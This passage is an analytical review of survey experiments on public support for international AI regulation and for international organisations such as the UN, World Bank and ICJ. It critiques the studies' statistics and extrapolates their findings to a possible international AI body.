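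The claim is mostly wrong for China if Chinese policy is compared with Chinese public opinion. Chinese respondents liked national rules made by governments best, and hardly cared whether the purpose was safety or innovation. This is close to the policy that Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to the Chinese government. On the level of the rules, that policy differs from public opinion only when compared with the average respondent across all seven countries. The Chinese government has also founded an international AI organisation and called for a global framework, so it is arguably keener on international governance than the Chinese respondents were.

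Fitting real policies into eight combinations also hides large differences. Lundgren and Tallberg give two examples of the most popular combination: the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A company that breaks the Act can be fined heavily, while the OECD's principles are not legally binding. Respondents could not express a preference between the two, because enforcement was not one of the features. Gallego and colleagues' experiment did include enforcement, and people strongly preferred agreements that had some.

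A stronger reason for caution is that nobody told respondents what safety rules would cost. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and alternatives to government regulation. They did so in the same six countries as the experiment on international agreements, at about the same time. On most subjects, the arguments about cost had the largest effect, reducing support for regulation. A government that emphasised lost jobs or slower growth might therefore bring public opinion closer to its existing policy.

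Even the least popular combination of options averaged about 4.5 on the seven-point scale, where 4 means neither support nor oppose, and the most popular averaged about 4.8. Some of this approval probably reflects how people use rating scales, since Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than others did. Still, the ratings suggest that many people would accept a policy that was not their first choice.

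A survey in six countries gives the finding on safety some independent support. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that citizens were far less enthusiastic about deregulating AI than their governments were. Given this result and the large American preference for safety, some governments probably now favour lighter rules than their citizens do.

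It is much less clear that citizens hold this against them. Dynata asked people how satisfied they were with their economy and political system, but not with their government's AI policy. Many could not have judged that policy, since most people in the Melbourne survey a year earlier didn't know of any AI policy in their own country.

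## What changes people's support for international organisations

Many people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment seemed to form their views on international AI rules while taking part. Such views could change again when people hear what an organisation costs, who runs it or what their government thinks of it. Political scientists have mostly tested the effects of such information on support for existing organisations, such as the UN and the World Bank, and not on views about governing AI.

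### A new bank beside an old one

*Politicising International Organisations as Geopolitical Tools* (Schweinberger, 2024), an early draft, tests whether a rival's new organisation changes support for an older one. It uses two banks as its example. The United States led the creation of the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, in 1944. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a similar bank led by China, opened in 2016.

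In October 2023, Schweinberger surveyed 2,104 people online in the United States and China. Everyone read that the "newly created" Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the World Bank were multilateral banks that partly competed and partly cooperated. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that China had led the creation of the AIIB, a third group read that the United States had led the creation of the World Bank, and a fourth read both facts. Respondents then said whether their own country should increase its funding for the World Bank (scored 1), keep it the same (0) or decrease it (−1).

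Only one of the six comparisons with the control groups showed a clear effect. Americans who learned about both countries' leadership were more willing to fund the World Bank. Reading only about China's role made no clear difference. With about 250 people in each group, a difference had to be roughly 0.13 or more to be statistically significant, the equivalent of 13 in every 100 people switching from "stay the same" to "increase".

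In China, where nearly half of respondents wanted to increase funding, support fell slightly among those who read about the American role, but the drop could be due to chance.

Schweinberger's explanation is that Americans who see the banks as tools of rival powers want to keep their own side's bank strong. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Even if the texts had no effect, six comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26).

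A more basic problem with the design is that even the control groups read that the AIIB was new and had taken infrastructure projects away from the World Bank. The experiment therefore can't show whether the existence of a new organisation changes support for an old one, only whether it matters who leads them. Schweinberger would have needed another group that read only about the World Bank.

### Praise, criticism and who delivers them

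Most people know little about international organisations, so they may use other people's statements, called cues, as a shortcut to an opinion. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) tested such cues on 9,673 adults in Germany, Britain and the United States in January 2015.

Each respondent outside the control group read a one-sentence message about an organisation. Dellmuth and Tallberg randomly varied whether the message praised or criticised the organisation, whether it concerned democracy or problem-solving, and whether it came from civil society groups, the respondent's own government or the organisation itself. In one version, most civil society groups praised the UN as highly democratic; in another, the UN admitted that it was highly undemocratic. Respondents then rated their confidence in the organisation from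 0 to 10, which Dellmuth and Tallberg use to measure how legitimate people believe it is. They did this for the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO), and either the EU or the North American trade agreement NAFTA.

On average, praise raised confidence by 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from civil society groups raised it by 0.36. Organisations' praise of themselves had no detectable effect, but confidence fell when they admitted faults. If self-praise had no effect, praise from governments would also have raised confidence by about 0.36, since the average for the three speakers was 0.24. It made no difference whether the message was about democracy or problem-solving.

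Dellmuth and Tallberg's figures don't support their conclusion that criticism is more powerful than praise, and that opponents of international organisations therefore have an easier task than defenders. The effects of praise (+0.240) and criticism (−0.277) differ in size by only 0.04. The significance test they report (*t* = 5.1) compares the two effects with their signs included, so it shows only that praise and criticism push confidence in opposite directions. With the same standard error of about 0.10, the difference in size gives a *t* of about 0.4, far below the usual threshold of about 2. Praise from governments and civil society groups had a larger effect than criticism from them. The overall average for praise is lower because the organisations' praise of themselves had so little effect.

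Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Communication by Global Elites* (2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that government criticism lowered confidence only among people who identified with a governing party. In the United States, only organisations' admissions of their own faults and praise from civil society groups had a clear effect.

Messages about the UN, the IMF and the WTO had clear effects more often than messages about the EU and NAFTA. Dellmuth and Tallberg suggest that years of political argument had made opinions of the EU and NAFTA harder to change. The difference may also reflect sample size, because effects are harder to detect in small samples. About 3,000 people rated each of the three global organisations, compared with 2,000 for the EU and 800 for NAFTA. The effects did not clearly differ in size between organisations.

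Respondents gave their ratings right after reading a single message that nobody contradicted, so the effects might fade or disappear in a real debate. Ghassim's texts barely changed people's views of global democracy. They cited no particular speaker, and one gave both sides.

### A rival with the deciding vote

The Americans in Schweinberger's study read about a rival country that led a competing organisation. Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, instead studied a rival with power inside an organisation that both countries belong to.

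In August 2020, 1,451 Americans read about an imaginary case at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Another country had sued the United States for breaking international law, the judges had split 7–7, and the court's president had cast the deciding vote against the United States. Some respondents read nothing about the president's nationality, while others read that the president came from China, Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or Britain.

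Han and Li measured the perceived legitimacy of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) by combining responses to four statements, such as "I believe the ICJ is necessary", into a single score. Having a Chinese court president lowered the score by 7.4 points out of 100, while presidents from the other countries had no clear effect. Most respondents still regarded the court as legitimate, even though it had just ruled against their country.

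Han and Li argue that people who know little about a court take the nationality of its leading judge as a sign of whose interests it serves. When they repeated the experiment in April 2021, the effect among 659 Americans was about as large as before. Among 667 Britons, who read that Britain had lost the case, a Chinese leading judge made no difference. British opinion of China was also poor at the time, so dislike of China probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

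The Russian result is weaker evidence that only a superpower rival matters. If the main groups were equal in size, only about 100 people read about a Russian president, so Han and Li could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Rivalry with China seems to have raised Americans' support for the World Bank and lowered it for the court. Both reactions make sense if Americans care which side controls an organisation, because they would then have reason to strengthen the World Bank against a competing Chinese bank and to doubt a court with a Chinese judge.

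### What leadership costs

Countries that lead an organisation often pay for much of its work. In July 2020, Brutger and Clark tested how Americans respond to this (*At What Cost?*, a 2021 draft of an article published in 2023).

About 1,875 adults read about the goals of either the UN or the World Bank. Some also read how much the United States pays, which for the UN was around 10 billion dollars a year, or a fifth of its budget. Others read about American influence, such as the veto in the Security Council, and another group read about both. Everyone then said on a five-point scale whether American funding should increase or decrease.

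The table shows the changes in support for funding, in points on that scale. The last two columns are estimates for people at the ends of the political spectrum, with the two organisations combined.

| Information | UN | World Bank | Extremely liberal people | Extremely conservative people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.53 | +0.22 |
| American influence | +0.15 | +0.06 | −0.20 | +0.36 |
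| Both | −0.04 | +0.06 | not estimated | not estimated |

Learning about the cost clearly reduced support for funding the UN. Learning about American influence raised support on average, but that increase could be due to chance. When people read both kinds of information, the effects roughly cancelled out.

The drop in support came from liberals, although Brutger and Clark had expected conservatives to object most to the cost. They suggest that people assume the largest donor has the most influence, which liberals consider unfair and conservatives like. A simpler possibility is that the figures surprised conservatives less because Republican politicians had complained about these payments for years.

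The wording may also have affected how liberals reacted to American influence. The World Bank text contained a claim that the bank favours allies and friends of the United States, while the UN text contained no such claim. Among the most liberal respondents, reading about American influence lowered support by 0.36 for the World Bank but only 0.05 for the UN. They may have objected to the favouritism rather than to American influence in general.

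Information about cost had no clear effect on how much people trusted the organisations or how fair and legitimate they considered them. People can evidently accept an organisation's authority and still want to pay less for it.

### Ideological fit

Surveys in some countries, but not in others, show that left-wing people trust international organisations more than right-wing people do, as political scientists have long expected. Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2024), in *Ideology and Legitimacy in Global Governance*, argue that this difference depends on whether people think an organisation shares their politics. They surveyed 12,821 adults online in Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States in late 2022.

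Respondents placed themselves and four organisations on a left–right scale. On average, they saw the UN and the World Health Organization as further left than the IMF and the World Bank, but Americans put all four on the left and Indonesians put all four on the right. People had more confidence in organisations whose politics seemed close to their own, although this pattern was weak in Indonesia. Adding the organisations' perceived politics to the statistical model increased the variation in confidence it explained from 5% to 11%, leaving most of it unexplained.

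These answers can't show what caused what, because people who like the UN may simply assume it agrees with them. Ecker-Ehrhardt and colleagues therefore also asked about imaginary organisations for migration, trade, climate change and peace-building. A control group read only that governments were discussing a new organisation. Other groups also read one sentence about its aims. The climate organisation, for example, would rely mainly on government regulation (a left-wing approach) or business innovation (a right-wing one).

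In all four areas, right-wing aims raised right-wing people's confidence relative to left-wing people's. Left-wing aims did not clearly change the gap. Ecker-Ehrhardt and colleagues think this is because respondents already expected a new international organisation to be left-wing. In the control groups, people further to the right had less confidence in the new organisation even though they knew nothing about its aims. Some of them may oppose any new international authority, but the effect of the right-wing aims suggests that many also cared about the organisation's politics.

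### Records and descriptions

New organisations may do better in surveys because they have no failures yet. People can judge the UN on its record, including the wars it failed to stop, but they know a future organisation only from the pollster's description, which rarely mentions drawbacks. If this explains the difference, a new organisation could lose its popularity soon after it opens.

This argument assumes that people judge the UN on what it has done, and there is some evidence that performance matters. In *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about how organisations such as the IMF and the UN Security Council made decisions and what they achieved. Both kinds of information changed how legitimate people believed the organisations were.

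The argument also assumes that people judge a new organisation by its description. In the ideology experiment, giving an organisation business-friendly aims changed who had confidence in it. Adding one phrase raised support for a world government by about 20 points in Ghassim and Pauli's study.

Other findings suggest that the contrast is less sharp. A single sentence of praise also raised confidence in the UN, so people had probably not formed a firm opinion from its record. Many know little about that record. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that only about 42% of people in 51 countries could identify the five permanent members of the Security Council.

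People also seem to base their first impression of a new organisation partly on the ones they already know, so the UN's reputation, good or bad, probably affects how they see a new body. Even before reading anything about a new organisation's aims, right-wing people had less confidence in it. In the 2017 ComRes survey, support for a new body was higher among people who were confident in the UN.

None of these experiments tested the argument directly by comparing how the same praise or criticism affects opinions of the UN and opinions of an imaginary organisation with the same powers. If the argument is right, opinions of the imaginary organisation should change more.

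### What might happen to an AI body

None of these experiments concerned AI, so it is only an inference that people would react the same way to a proposed AI body once it had a name, a budget and opponents. The effect sizes give a rough idea of which reactions would matter most. This table shows each effect as a percentage of the full length of the response scale.

| What respondents read | What they rated | Change (%) |
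|---|---|---|
| A Chinese judge cast the deciding vote against the United States | Legitimacy of the court | −7.4 |
| The United States pays a fifth of the UN's budget | American funding for the UN | −5.9 |
| Civil society groups praise an organisation | Confidence in it | +3.6 |
| Criticism of an organisation (average of all speakers) | Confidence in it | −2.8 |

These changes are modest, and none would be likely to turn a large majority against an AI body. But each came from a sentence or two in a survey, and months of public argument could change opinion more.

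Rivalry would probably matter most in the United States and China. People there would judge which side an AI body was on by its name, headquarters and director. American support would probably fall if a Chinese official could rule against an American laboratory, and Chinese support might fall in the opposite case. Americans who heard about WAICO, China's new AI organisation, might become more supportive of a US-led alternative, but the only evidence for this is Schweinberger's one clear result. In countries outside the rivalry, such as Britain, the director's nationality would probably matter less.

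How a body's budget affects public support would depend on the body's job. A panel of experts is cheap, while an AI research lab modelled on CERN would need expensive computers. A high cost would probably make people less willing to pay for the body without making them trust it less. In the United States, a high cost might put off liberals most, although they tend to be the most willing to fund international organisations.

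Opponents of an international AI body would probably persuade people on their own political side first. The White House has already rejected global governance of AI, and its criticism of a particular body would presumably influence Republicans more than Democrats. Endorsements from civil society groups would help the body more than its own publicity. AI companies would probably join the debate too, but none of these experiments tested messages from companies.

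Support might also be fairly firm. Most voters in the Maryland survey approved of an international AI agency even after reading arguments against it. However, they did not hear those arguments from a president or party they supported, as they would in a real campaign.

It is hardest to predict how much support will depend on whether people share an organisation's ideology. Many people would probably expect an international AI regulator to be left-wing, which would reduce its support on the right unless its founders emphasised aims such as business innovation. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's economic ideology made little difference to whether they preferred international AI rules. Ideology may matter only once a particular body has a programme and political parties have taken sides on it.
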